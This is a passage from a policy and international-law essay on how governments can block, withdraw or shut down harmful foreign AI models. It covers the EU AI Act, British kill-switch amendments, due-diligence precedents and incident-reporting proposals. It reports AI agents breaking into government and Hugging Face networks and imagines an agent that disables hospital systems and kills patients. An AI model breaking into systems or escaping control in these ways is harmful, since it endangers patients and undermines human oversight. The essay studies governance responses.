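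A government can also order internet providers to block a site. Brazil's Supreme Court did this to the social network X on 30 August 2024, after X had defied orders to remove accounts and had no legal representative in the country. The court also threatened to fine people who used a VPN to reach the site. In September the site briefly reappeared for many Brazilians when X changed the company that carried its traffic. X said this was an accident. But X did not want to lose Brazil, so it paid its fines, blocked the accounts and appointed a representative, and the site was back by 8 October.

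A country can protect itself from some dangers by blocking a foreign model. If the model is giving hospitals the wrong drug doses, the health ministry can stop them using it that day without asking anyone in Washington or Beijing. But a block is nearly useless against an attack from abroad. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, mentions reports that AI agents from American developers attacked government bodies in Australia and Canada. An Australian ban on every American chatbot would not have affected those agents, because they were not serving Australians.

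A government that blocked a model to punish its developer for an attack would also deprive its own hospitals of a tool for finding security flaws.

### The European Union's power over models on its market

The European Union can threaten to close a market of about 450 million people. Its AI Act of 2024 applies to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most developers outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it. The act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American FRONTIER Act. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

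Article 93 is the closest thing the EU has to a shutdown rule for these models. It lets the Commission request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses such a request can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, equal to 75 days of the highest daily fine under the American Kill Switch Act.

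The Commission can evaluate a model and demand access to it, including its source code. It can require a developer to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". It can also open a formal dialogue with the developer and make any resulting promises legally binding. These steps work much better for a model with a lasting fault than for an agent that will finish its attack within a day.

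The Commission could not have used these powers during the June dispute over Fable 5. Developers' duties began in August 2025, but enforcement started only on 2 August 2026, seven weeks after the American order. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing many of the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, but not the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. The Commission does not appear to have ordered anyone to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the first four months of enforcement.

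Even a successful order would have limited reach. A developer could obey it by refusing European customers while the model kept running in Virginia, and an agent using that model could still break into a hospital in Lyon. The act applies to some AI systems abroad if people use their output in the EU. But a hospital under attack is not obviously "using" the attacker's output, and the power to withdraw general-purpose models is in a separate part of the act.

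Another gap is that the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI's own tests and mainly used a research model. If they had attacked a French hospital instead, the Commission would probably have had trouble using Article 93, since it could hardly withdraw a model that had never been on the market.

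People outside Europe could benefit more when the Commission asks a developer to repair a model. A developer that has to add a safeguard for European customers may find it cheaper to add it to every copy than to maintain two versions. A Kenyan hospital could then get a safer model even if Kenya's government hadn't asked for one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this spread of European rules through global companies the "Brussels effect".

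The developer may instead delay or withhold the model in Europe. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI that found 11 percent of model releases were delayed or withheld in the EU compared with the United States, and 7 percent in Britain. Smith blames regulation, but the percentages alone do not prove that, since companies also delay releases for commercial reasons. They suggest that even a large, rich market sometimes has to wait.

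### Could a small market do the same?

Any country can copy Article 93 of the EU AI Act, but few have a market as valuable as the EU's. Suppose a developer earns $10 billion a year in the EU and $20 million in Kenya. It would build a $100 million safeguard if the EU demanded one, but would probably leave Kenya if only Kenya did.

Kenya needs less bargaining power to get a model off its market than to get the developer to change the model or keep supplying it, because the developer loses little by leaving. If a small country asks for too much, the developer may therefore cut off access that the country feared losing.

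After Nigeria's competition authority fined Meta $220 million in 2024, Meta said in court documents that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from the country. Withdrawal would have hurt both Meta and the Nigerian businesses that sell through those sites. Meta stayed, but Nigeria has more than 200 million people, and a smaller country might not want to take that risk.

Brazil has used its market to change how a company develops AI. In July 2024 its data protection authority barred Meta from training AI on Brazilians' posts. It lifted the ban in late August, after Meta agreed to tell users about the training and make it easier for them to object. Meta could meet this demand easily, and Brazil is one of its largest markets, so a small country should not expect the same success with a demand that is harder to meet.

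Small countries can do better by acting together. Malta has about half a million people, but a developer that breaks the AI Act there risks losing the whole EU market. East African governments could try something similar by adopting the same rules and agreeing to withdraw a model together. They would have to trust one another to keep to the agreement, and their combined market would still be much poorer than Europe's.

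### When a foreign company ignores an order

The American company Clearview AI copied billions of photographs from the internet to build a face-recognition service, which it sells to police. Between 2022 and 2024, regulators in Italy, Greece, France and the Netherlands imposed penalties of about €96 million on it. Clearview had apparently paid none of this by late 2025. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and that EU law does not apply to it.

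The regulators had little leverage over Clearview. It had no property in Europe for them to seize, they could not threaten it with the loss of European sales, and American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The Dutch authority said it would look into holding the company's directors personally responsible. That might discourage them from traveling to the Netherlands, where they could be arrested, as Turkey arrested the French officer Demons when the *Lotus* docked.

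Kenya had more success against Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project co-founded by Sam Altman that scanned people's irises to prove they were human. In August 2023 the government suspended Worldcoin's operations, and police raided its Nairobi premises and seized equipment. In May 2025 Kenya's High Court ordered it to delete the data it had collected. Kenya is a far smaller market than the EU, but Worldcoin needed people and machines in Nairobi to scan Kenyans' eyes, whereas Clearview could copy Europeans' photographs from the United States.

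The leading AI developers will probably obey most European orders, because they have more to lose in Europe than Clearview did. Orders would be harder to enforce against the mid-sized firm in Colgan and colleagues' example, which adapts a licensed model and loses control of it. If the firm has no business in the country its agent attacks, that country's regulator can fine it repeatedly without collecting any money.

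### Britain's argument over a kill switch

In 2026 Britain tried to decide which of these powers to adopt. Its position is unusually strong for a country that, as Smith writes, has no developer of general-purpose models of its own. The main American developers have offices in London, and Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, is based there. The government's AI Security Institute tests these companies' models. But Britain depends on access to American and Chinese models, so it also has to worry about being cut off.

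The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill sets rules for protecting essential services such as health, energy and drinking water. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment adding a power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems they provide, in an emergency. Eleven other MPs and the campaign group ControlAI backed the amendment, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

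Under Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an important network had been compromised, that an AI system provided by a data centre had caused or contributed to this, and that the result was a catastrophic risk. Large-scale disruption to essential services and severe, large-scale harm to human life would both count as catastrophic.

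Data centres would have to install the equipment needed to obey an order, keep a secure line to the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. The minister would have to explain any shutdown to Parliament within seven days. If officials closed an operator's premises or systems because it had broken the rules, the operator could ask the High Court to cancel the measures or award compensation. A data centre could reopen only after reporting on the incident and taking steps to prevent another.

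These duties would solve some of the practical problems that make it hard to stop an AI system quickly in the United States. A British official would know whom to call, and staff would have practised what to do. If an agent in a data centre in Slough were attacking British hospitals, the power could save hours.

ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the shutdown power as covering data centres in the UK, so it would not stop an AI agent running in Virginia.

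Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argued that the amendment would also help if someone in Britain were developing superintelligent AI, meaning AI that could compromise national security by itself. The amendment's text does not support this well, because it requires an existing compromise and covers only AI systems available to many people in Britain or to essential services. A secret model that had not yet attacked anything would meet neither condition. The American bills count deaths abroad, but the British power would probably not cover an AI agent in Britain that attacked only Kenyan hospitals, because the networks in question appear to be those that British essential services rely on.

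The bill went to the House of Lords without Sobel's power, and in a July appeal in PoliticsHome, Sobel urged peers to take up the idea. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, proposed his own shutdown amendment, as TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems* reports. He and Baroness Kidron also proposed adding "an AI product or service" to the bill's list of regulated digital services, to establish whether the bill covered AI at all, according to UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

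The UK government rejected the calls for a shutdown power on 11 September. The Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", according to *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack by rogue AI* (Lloyd, 2026). *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) puts the objection more bluntly in its headline and adds that those superintelligences would be "created in the US".

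Supporters of a British switch could accept that it would not reach American data centres and still want it. Miotti wrote on X that Britain is not truly sovereign over AI if it cannot "pull the plug" on threats on its own soil. A dangerous agent could end up in a British data centre even if Britain had no frontier developer of its own. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, adds that British firms need to rely less on foreign technology.

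I think the supporters have the stronger argument, provided they don't overstate what the switch can do. It would help with a minority of attacks, at a modest cost to data-centre operators, and the court and Parliament would have some check on its use. A country may also find it easier to ask Washington for a fast shutdown if it can offer one in return. But the switch would not make Britain much less dependent on the United States.

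Some supporters want to go further. On the day of the rejection, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They asked him to back Sobel's separate bill to ban superintelligent AI and to seek an international agreement. The government opposed the bill. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

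Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had already effectively banned superintelligence, because it lacked the power supplies and data centres to build it and copyright law made training such a model illegal. Breese reports that John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, said Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the copyright owners, but this is different from a ban on training. Even if Narayan were right, his argument should not reassure British hospitals, because any such system that threatened them would come from abroad.

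### British orders to users and foreign developers

The government preferred other powers. Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that by early September ministers were considering ways to restrict access to AI systems that seriously threatened national security. Townsend (2026) reports in *UK Moves to Block High-Risk Tech Suppliers From Critical Infrastructure* that ministers had also proposed late amendments on risky technology suppliers.

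The supplier amendments in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026) would let a minister order an essential service to stop using, remove or disable a particular company's products. The power would apply whether the supplier is British or provides its service from abroad. The minister would have to consider the order necessary and proportionate to a risk to national security.

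Under this approach, the order goes to the British customer, and a hospital in Leeds cannot ignore a British minister the way Clearview ignored the Dutch regulator. Kenya could adopt the same rule now, because it would need influence only over Kenyan hospitals, not over the supplier.

However, the hospital could lose a model it relied on, and the minister could keep the reasons secret or forbid the hospital to disclose the order. The minister would normally have to consult the hospital and the supplier first, but could skip the consultation for national security reasons. The amendments do not require the government to provide a replacement.

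On 19 October the UK government tabled a clause aimed at AI developers. It is meant to help officials learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith, who criticises the clause, describes its reach as much wider, saying it would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and penalise those that refused.

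A developer could come under the clause without selling anything directly to the British government. Smith explains that the developer could count as a critical supplier if an energy company or data centre used its model. This could apply even if the energy company had built its system on a downloaded open-weight model, whose developer might not know it had a British user.

Parliament was due to debate the clause on 26 October, and Smith complained that this would probably be Parliament's only real chance to examine it. The government still planned to consult the industry and write detailed regulations, so passing the bill would not settle how the powers would work. The clause is mainly about inspections and tests, and neither description of it includes a power to order a foreign model shut down.

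British officials could inspect an office in San Francisco only if the developer cooperated to keep its British customers and London staff. That should be enough to get answers from OpenAI or Anthropic, but a Chinese developer with no British business could ignore the officials. A developer might also delay releasing its next model in Britain to avoid the tests, although a company that already shares its models with the AI Security Institute has less reason to.

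A country such as Kenya would probably learn little from the inspections. Telecompaper reports that the government also planned to limit international information sharing under the bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If British testers found that a model could disable hospital networks, this restriction might stop them from warning Kenyan officials.

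### Making attacks do less damage

Hardening is the only one of the four tools that can work against an unidentified attacker, and it needs no cooperation from the host state. For example, a hospital can fix a weak password wherever the attacker is.

The British government has been using frontier AI to look for vulnerabilities in its own code. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, told Parliament on 12 October that two pilot programmes had found and addressed 1,352 vulnerabilities in 548 collections of code across 18 departments. The method finds real flaws, but Narayan did not say how serious they were or how many remained, so it is unclear how much safer the departments have become. The government is extending the programme.

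The UK is less prepared for an attack that succeeds. Narayan, its AI minister, said that officials were taking the "first steps" towards a plan for responding when AI agents cause serious harm. Collins's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that Narayan also expected some attacks to get through. A poorer country's defences are unlikely to hold up better.

Britain also depends on foreign companies to harden its systems. The government had to work with AI developers and the US government to keep its AI Security Institute's pre-release access to new models. If Washington withdrew a model, as it did in June, British departments could lose the tool they use to find flaws.

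A country with little money can start with simpler measures. In the hypothetical attack that killed fourteen patients, the agent disabled systems that three hospitals shared. Separate networks might have confined the damage to one hospital. Offline copies of patient records would have helped staff keep treating people while the systems were down, and staff with a phone line to neighbouring hospitals could have arranged transfers for the most urgent cases. These measures don't require advanced AI, but they do require staff, equipment and regular practice.

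The same preparations help when a foreign government cuts off a useful model. Fable 5 was unavailable for nineteen days, so a health ministry could ask each hospital to show that it can work safely for three weeks without foreign AI services. A hospital could start by turning its model off for one quiet afternoon and writing down what stops working.

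## Does international law oblige the host state to act?

Neither the American bills nor the Chinese rules would require an official to stop a model to protect people abroad, but international law might. It bars a distant state's police from operating in the host state, as the *Lotus* judgment confirmed, but it also limits the harm that the host state may let people on its territory do to other countries.

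### From a smelter to the climate

In the 1920s, sulphur fumes from a privately owned smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted over the border and damaged crops and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration. The tribunal awarded the United States $78,000 in 1938, and in 1941 it set limits on the smelter's emissions. It held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, to cause injury by fumes in another state, if the consequences are serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing".

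The International Court of Justice applied a similar idea to a different kind of harm in the Corfu Channel case of 1949. Two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors had died. The court did not establish who laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships. The court said that every state has a duty not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of ...".

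Britain had also sent ships back to clear the minefield and collect evidence, and the court found that this violated Albania's sovereignty. But it let Britain rely on indirect evidence, because Albania controlled the territory where the proof was. The same reasoning could help a country if an AI agent attacked its hospitals and the developer had all the logs.

In the Pulp Mills case of 2010, Argentina complained about mills on a river it shares with Uruguay. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but not that the mills had polluted the river. It also held that states must assess industrial projects in advance for the risk of serious cross-border harm and supervise the companies that run them.

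The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains the most detailed version of the duty. The commission is a group of legal experts that develops international law for the United Nations. Its articles are not a treaty, though courts cite them. Under the articles, dangerous activities need the state's authorisation before they begin, and the state must prepare for emergencies and warn other states without delay when one occurs. A threatened state can demand consultation but cannot veto the activity.

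In July 2025 the International Court of Justice (ICJ) confirmed in an advisory opinion on climate change that the duty to prevent significant environmental harm is customary law, which binds states even without a treaty. The court also confirmed that the duty covers harm with many sources in many countries. The opinion is not binding, but it is the court's fullest recent account of what the duty requires.

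### Effort, not success

The standard in these cases is due diligence, the care that a state can reasonably take. This is a duty of conduct, not of result. If American officials had passed sensible laws, enforced them and responded quickly to a warning, the United States might have broken no rule even though fourteen patients died.

A state can only take care over something it knows about, or should know about, and can influence. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, treats knowledge and the ability to act as the two conditions for the duty. The International Law Commission expects more care where the possible harm is worse, and more from a rich state with a capable government than from a poor one.

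A state cannot use its own weak laws as an excuse for failing to act. In 1872 an arbitration tribunal considered Britain's failure to stop the *Alabama*, a warship built in England for the Confederacy during the American Civil War. Britain argued for a standard based on the care governments ordinarily took at home. The tribunal objected that this standard overlooked a neutral state's duty to amend its laws when they were insufficient. The United States won that case, so it would find it awkward to argue now that no American statute let it stop a dangerous model.

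### The fourteen deaths again

In the hypothetical attack on three hospitals abroad, the shipping company's agent used a model running in Virginia. Whether the United States has broken the duty depends on the kind of harm, what officials knew, what they could do, and whether they already had the power to stop the model.

Deaths are serious enough harm under any version of the rule, but how they happened may matter. The International Law Commission's articles cover only harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences", and its commentary requires those consequences to come from the activity's physical nature. Fumes clearly qualify. A lawyer for the hospitals' government could argue that the whole chain was physical, since electrical signals disabled machines and people died. The United States would reply that the danger came from the information in the signals, not their physical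 nature. No international court has decided this question.

The Corfu Channel rule has no such limit, but it is hard to apply for another reason. A UN group of government experts adapted it to computers in 2015, saying that states should not knowingly let their territory be used for "internationally wrongful acts". Normally only states and a few other bodies can commit such acts, and here nobody intended the attack. One solution is to ask whether the attack would have been wrongful if a state had carried it out. Disabling three hospitals very likely would have been wrongful. Wrong drug doses from a model that the hospitals chose to buy are much less like an attack, so the injured state would have to rely on the broader duty to prevent harm.

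**Knowledge.** In the Corfu Channel case, the court refused to presume that a state knows everything that happens on its territory. A second UN expert group said in 2021 that a state need act only if it is aware of the activity or has been notified of it in good faith, and that it need not monitor all computer activity. American officials might therefore have no duty to act in the first hours of the attack, but they could not claim ignorance once the hospitals' government sent them the addresses of the attacking machines.

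A host state would find it harder to claim that it did not know about the general risk. The International Law Commission asks what a properly informed observer would have foreseen, and expects states to keep looking for dangerous activities. After the break-ins of 2026, a host state should expect that AI agents may break into computers abroad. This supports a claim that it should have regulated testing and deployment before the attack, even if it could not have known about this particular agent.

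The law would expect more of the United States than of a poorer host state, because the United States is better able to act. It has courts, technical experts and the developer within its reach, and in June it got two models withdrawn within hours. A poorer state might have only a few officials who understand its data centres. The articles also apply where a state has jurisdiction or control outside its territory. If the same developer ran the model in Abu Dhabi, the Emirates would have the main duty as host, but the hospitals' government could argue that the United States also had to use its power over the company.

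**A shutdown power** probably raises what the law expects of a state. The ICJ expects a state to use "all the means at its disposal", and the court added in its climate opinion that states should use readily available technology to address a risk. Under either American bill, the Secretary "may" issue an order, but discretion under domestic law does not excuse a state from an international duty. If the Secretary had good evidence, could suspend the shipping company's account with little disruption and refused, the hospitals' government would have a strong case. The case would be weaker if the only effective step was to withdraw the model from everyone, because other hospitals would lose it too.

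A government that refuses to create a shutdown power still risks breaching its duty, which includes having adequate laws. But it is easier to prove that a government ignored a power it had than that it should have created one.

### The state's own failure

None of this makes the attack an act of the United States. International law attributes conduct to a state when it is carried out by a government body, or by a private company acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Neither applies to the shipping company. The ICJ explained in the climate opinion that a state that fails to regulate private companies is responsible for that failure, even if their conduct is not attributed to it.

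The attacks during tests by Britain's AI Security Institute would be much easier to attribute to a state, because the institute is part of the British government. A foreign state whose citizens were among the victims could treat the tests as British conduct, but it would still have to show that the intrusions breached an international obligation.

The distinction also affects compensation. According to the ICJ, a state can be responsible for a wrongful act that caused no damage, but it owes compensation only for damage with a "sufficiently direct and certain" link to that act. Suppose the agent runs for 30 hours, thirteen of the patients die on the first day, and the warning reaches Washington in the 28th hour. Officials who ignore it may be responsible for the last death but could not have prevented the other thirteen. To be compensated for those deaths, the hospitals' government would have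 to show that better regulation beforehand would have stopped the attack.

### Do states accept the duty for computers and AI?

Governments disagree about whether due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace or only good behaviour. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from a NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre in Estonia, collects their published positions. France, Germany, Japan, Australia and eight other countries in its list regard due diligence as binding, and in 2024 the African Union took the same view. Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as voluntary. New Zealand may have changed its position, since CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that it published a new one in 2025.

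CCDCOE's two lists include neither the United States nor China, which together host most frontier models. China has said that no state "shall knowingly allow" the use of its territory for computer activities that undermine national security or interests. This sounds like an obligation, but China does not identify its legal source or say who judges what those interests are. The distant states most likely to rely on the duty have mostly been clearer about it than the United States and China.

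Even the governments that accept the duty disagree about its scope:

| Position | How it would apply to the hospitals |
|---|---|
| Austria | The host state must at least tell the injured state about the attack, and breaks its duty if it refuses to investigate |
| Czech Republic | Serious disruption of healthcare can count, even without physical damage |
| Denmark | Minor disruption is not enough, and a failure to act can justify retaliation |
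| Costa Rica | Non-physical harm counts, and the activity that caused it need not be unlawful |
| African Union | What a host state must do depends on its money and technical ability |

Costa Rica's position would cover the widest range of AI harms, including those from a lawful product that goes wrong. It is also unusual, so it is weak evidence of what other states accept.

UN negotiations from 2021 to 2025 did not settle this question. Gronke and Steinbrecher (2026), in *International law*, found that some governments, including those of the EU, Japan and Australia, wanted to work out how existing law applies to computers, while others, including Russia, China, Iran and Cuba, wanted new binding rules. Brazil and the Philippines thought that working out how existing law applies could lead to new binding rules. A government that says new rules are necessary can still accept that the old ones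 apply, but a reluctant host state can use that government's argument as an excuse to wait.

Scholars disagree about the law's structure as well. Coco and de Souza Dias, in *‘Cyber Due Diligence’*, argue that even without a special cyber rule, states have a patchwork of existing duties to protect people, any of which might apply. Critics answer that due diligence does not by itself create duties for every activity, so a lawyer must first identify a rule that requires care and then ask how much it requires. Ridings (2026), in *Due Diligence at a Crossroads*, describes a shift among scholars towards the critics' view. The patchwork view seems more useful for AI, since it lets a lawyer choose an existing rule that fits the harm instead of waiting for one about AI models.

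The right to life may oblige a host state to act. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this right already requires states to regulate dangerous AI, including systems that humans no longer control. The European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from natural disasters, so the threat need not come from a person. The paper extends the duty to threats that begin in one state and kill people in another. This argument applies well to an escaped agent, but it will be hard to use against the two main host states. The United States has long resisted applying the main human rights treaty to people outside its territory, and China has signed that treaty but not ratified it.

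According to the International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law*, the commission took up the whole subject in 2025 and put Penelope Ridings in charge. Her first report appeared in 2026, and UNIDIR expects the work to help clarify the cyber rules. But the commission's 2001 articles came from a project it began in 1978, so frontier models may change a great deal before it finishes this one.

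### What the injured state could do

The hospitals' government should start with a formal notice, which it can send within an hour. The notice should name the machines, describe the deaths and ask for a specific step, such as suspending an account. Unlike a general protest against American AI, it would give the host state the knowledge on which the duty depends and provide evidence for any later claim, though it would not compel anyone to act.

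If the host state refuses, the injured state may be able to take countermeasures. These are acts that would break an obligation to the host state but are lawful as a response to its own breach. The injured state could, for example, suspend a trade concession it owed the United States under a treaty. It must normally ask the host state to comply first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. Countermeasures must be proportionate, must not involve force and must end once the host state complies.

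Disabling the attacking machines remotely is the countermeasure most likely to save a patient, but its legality may depend on whether due diligence is a binding duty. If it is, and the United States has breached it, the injured state might be legally justified in interfering with a computer in Virginia. If due diligence is voluntary, the United States broke no rule by ignoring the notice, so the injured state cannot justify the interference as a countermeasure. It could still plead necessity, a narrow defence for a state with no other way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. Whichever justification applies, few small countries have the skill to disable the machines remotely, and one that tried might shut down the wrong machine.

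The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear a case against a state only if that state consents. Canada consented to the Trail Smelter arbitration, but the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the ICJ's jurisdiction in the 1980s, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it generally. An injured state would therefore need a treaty in which the host state had agreed to let the court decide this kind of dispute. Without such a treaty, it could ask the UN General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as happened with climate change. That opinion took more than two years and did not decide any country's liability.

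The International Court of Justice can act quickly when it has jurisdiction. On 2 March 1999 Germany asked it to stop Arizona from executing a German citizen, Walter LaGrand. The next day the court ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution, but Arizona executed him that same day. The court later held that such orders are binding, but it had no means of enforcing this one.

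The hospitals and the patients' families could instead sue the developer in the United States, where it has assets and must obey the courts. An American judge can issue a temporary order within a day or so, sometimes before hearing the other side. This is probably the only legal way to force a developer to act quickly if the government would not. But the hospitals would have to know which company to sue, find an American lawyer overnight and persuade the judge that they were likely to win.

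A claim for compensation would take much longer, and an American court might send it abroad. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, a federal judge in New York sent the victims' claims against the plant's American parent company, Union Carbide, to the Indian courts. The hospitals would have a better argument than the Bhopal victims for keeping their case in an American court, because the model, its records and its engineers would be in the United States.

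They would do worse against the US government. The law that allows many suits for official negligence excludes injuries suffered in a foreign country, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that the exclusion applies even if the negligence occurred in the United States. Under the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, by contrast, a state may not refuse people access to its courts because the injury happened abroad.

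| Response | Could it stop the attack within hours? | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Formal notice and request | Yes, if the host state cooperates | The right contact and some evidence of the source |
| Disabling the attacking machines | Possibly | Technical skill and a disputed legal justification |
| Suspending a treaty concession | Very unlikely | A breach by the host state and something it would miss |
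| Emergency order from an American judge | Perhaps within a day or two | A known developer and an American lawyer |
| Case before the ICJ | Very unlikely | The host state's consent |
| Claim for compensation | No | Proof of fault and of what it caused |

Even a successful claim may pay late. The ICJ ordered Albania to compensate Britain in 1949, and Albania paid in the 1990s.

### Is it unlawful to cut off a service?

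A hospital in Lyon that loses access to its AI model has a much weaker claim than a hospital under attack. The ICJ considered a similar question in 1986 about the United States' trade embargo on Nicaragua. It held that a state need not keep trading with another unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to. But it found that the embargo had broken a treaty of friendship and commerce between the two countries.

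The duty to prevent cross-border harm probably would not help the Lyon hospital either. The International Law Commission limited its articles to physical consequences partly to exclude harm from states' economic policies, and a decision to stop supplying a service resembles such a policy. World trade rules on services mainly protect foreign sellers rather than buyers, and they have an exception for national security. The hospital might sue the developer for breach of contract, but many contracts excuse a company that stops service because its government ordered it to.

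The hospital's best argument would be that patients' lives are at risk. In 2018 Iran complained to the ICJ about renewed American sanctions, and the court ordered the United States to remove obstacles to exporting medicines, medical devices, food, and parts and services for aircraft safety. A model that doctors rely on in emergencies could resemble those supplies. But the court's jurisdiction came from a 1955 treaty between the two countries, and on the day of the order the United States announced that it would end the treaty.

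The right to life might also apply if officials knew that a sudden withdrawal would kill patients and gave no warning. This would extend the argument in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* from dangerous models to useful ones, and no court has gone that far. A threat to cut off France unless it changed its laws might count as unlawful coercion, though the Nicaragua judgment suggests that economic pressure alone rarely does.

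An American official who is unsure which account is attacking a foreign hospital therefore runs little risk of breaking international law by withdrawing the model from everyone. Waiting to identify the account is legally riskier, even if it would keep the model running in Lyon.

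## What would make another country's shutdown power dependable?

International law gives the government whose three hospitals were attacked a claim against the host state, but no dependable way to stop the agent the same night. Officials and researchers have proposed arrangements that might help. Their usefulness to a distant state depends on who can trigger a stop, whether harm to foreigners counts as a reason for one, whether the distant state learns of the incident while the agent is still running, and what the host state loses by refusing to act. A country that relies on foreign models also needs protection from suddenly losing access to them, which few of the proposals address.

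### Requests between governments

After a reactor exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986, the Soviet government announced nothing for two days. By then, a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. That September, states adopted a convention that requires a country to notify any other countries a nuclear accident may affect, and to keep a contact point available at all hours. The United States and China have joined it.

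AI has no such convention. In 2024 UN members opened a directory of government contacts for computer incidents, and more than 100 states have named a contact. A health ministry could use it to find the right official abroad, but that official would have no duty to stop anything.

A procedure for AI incidents could require the host state to respond quickly while still letting it decide whether to order a shutdown. The affected country's ministry would send a standard form with the addresses of the attacking machines, the times of the attack and samples of any malicious code. The host state would have to acknowledge the form within an hour, pass the evidence to the data-centre operator, and give written reasons if it refused to act. This would save the time officials now lose working out whom to call.

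Several groups have proposed parts of this. The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States and China to set up an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns. This would be of little use to a country such as Kenya unless one of them passed the warning on. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy recommendations, calls for secure channels for governments to share information about models' capabilities and risks. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to adopt common standards for reporting incidents.

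The definition of an incident also matters. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* describes an incident that the EU's definition would exclude because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission has partly closed this gap with guidelines that also count serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as incidents. An international procedure would do better to cover any break-in by an AI agent from the start, since a hospital needs to know about an intruder before its machines fail.

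The host state would still decide whether to stop the agent, and refusing would cost it little beyond a written record that it knew.

The same contacts could warn of cut-offs. In June 2026 no foreign government was told in advance that Anthropic's two models were about to become unavailable. Promising affected health ministries 24 hours' notice, except when a delay would be dangerous, would place very little burden on the United States.

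### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. He hopes that the G20, a group of large economies, will agree a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds its presidency. Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- AI systems follow human wishes, and people can notice a malfunction and "step in".
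- Developers share what they know about the dangers with officials and citizens, and report incidents quickly.
- Outside experts can check how well developers manage those dangers.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The ability to "step in" is the closest of these to a shutdown power. But the announcement does not specify who would step in, and it puts no duty on a host state to stop a system that is harming people elsewhere. Incident reporting is more promising, though distant states would gain almost nothing from it if the final text required developers to inform only their home government. If developers had to inform every affected government, a health ministry could learn of an attack from the developer instead of from the news.

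Burnham also offered other countries the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute could help a country with no testers of its own much sooner than a compact could, for instance by checking a model before the country's hospitals adopt it. Britain would have to ensure that its planned limits on sharing information under its cyber bill did not hinder this help.

The G20 works by consensus and cannot pass binding rules, so the United States could block the compact or ignore it. Stan (2026) reports in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies. On 2 September, under the American presidency, G20 ministers called on members to "preserve national sovereignty in the governance of emerging technologies", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. They still allowed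 for "engagement in international discussions", which is probably as much as Britain can count on for now.

Britain might go ahead with whichever countries agree. The Greek news site Enikos, relaying a report by Politico, describes the plan as a "coalition of the willing" and mentions American reservations, Chinese ambitions and a tight timetable. A coalition without the United States and China would include very few host states. Its members could still make incident reports a condition of selling AI in their markets, so they would at least learn what had happened. Britain intends to seek international agreement before it introduces a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it may have no domestic example to offer.

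### The United Nations and the network of AI institutes

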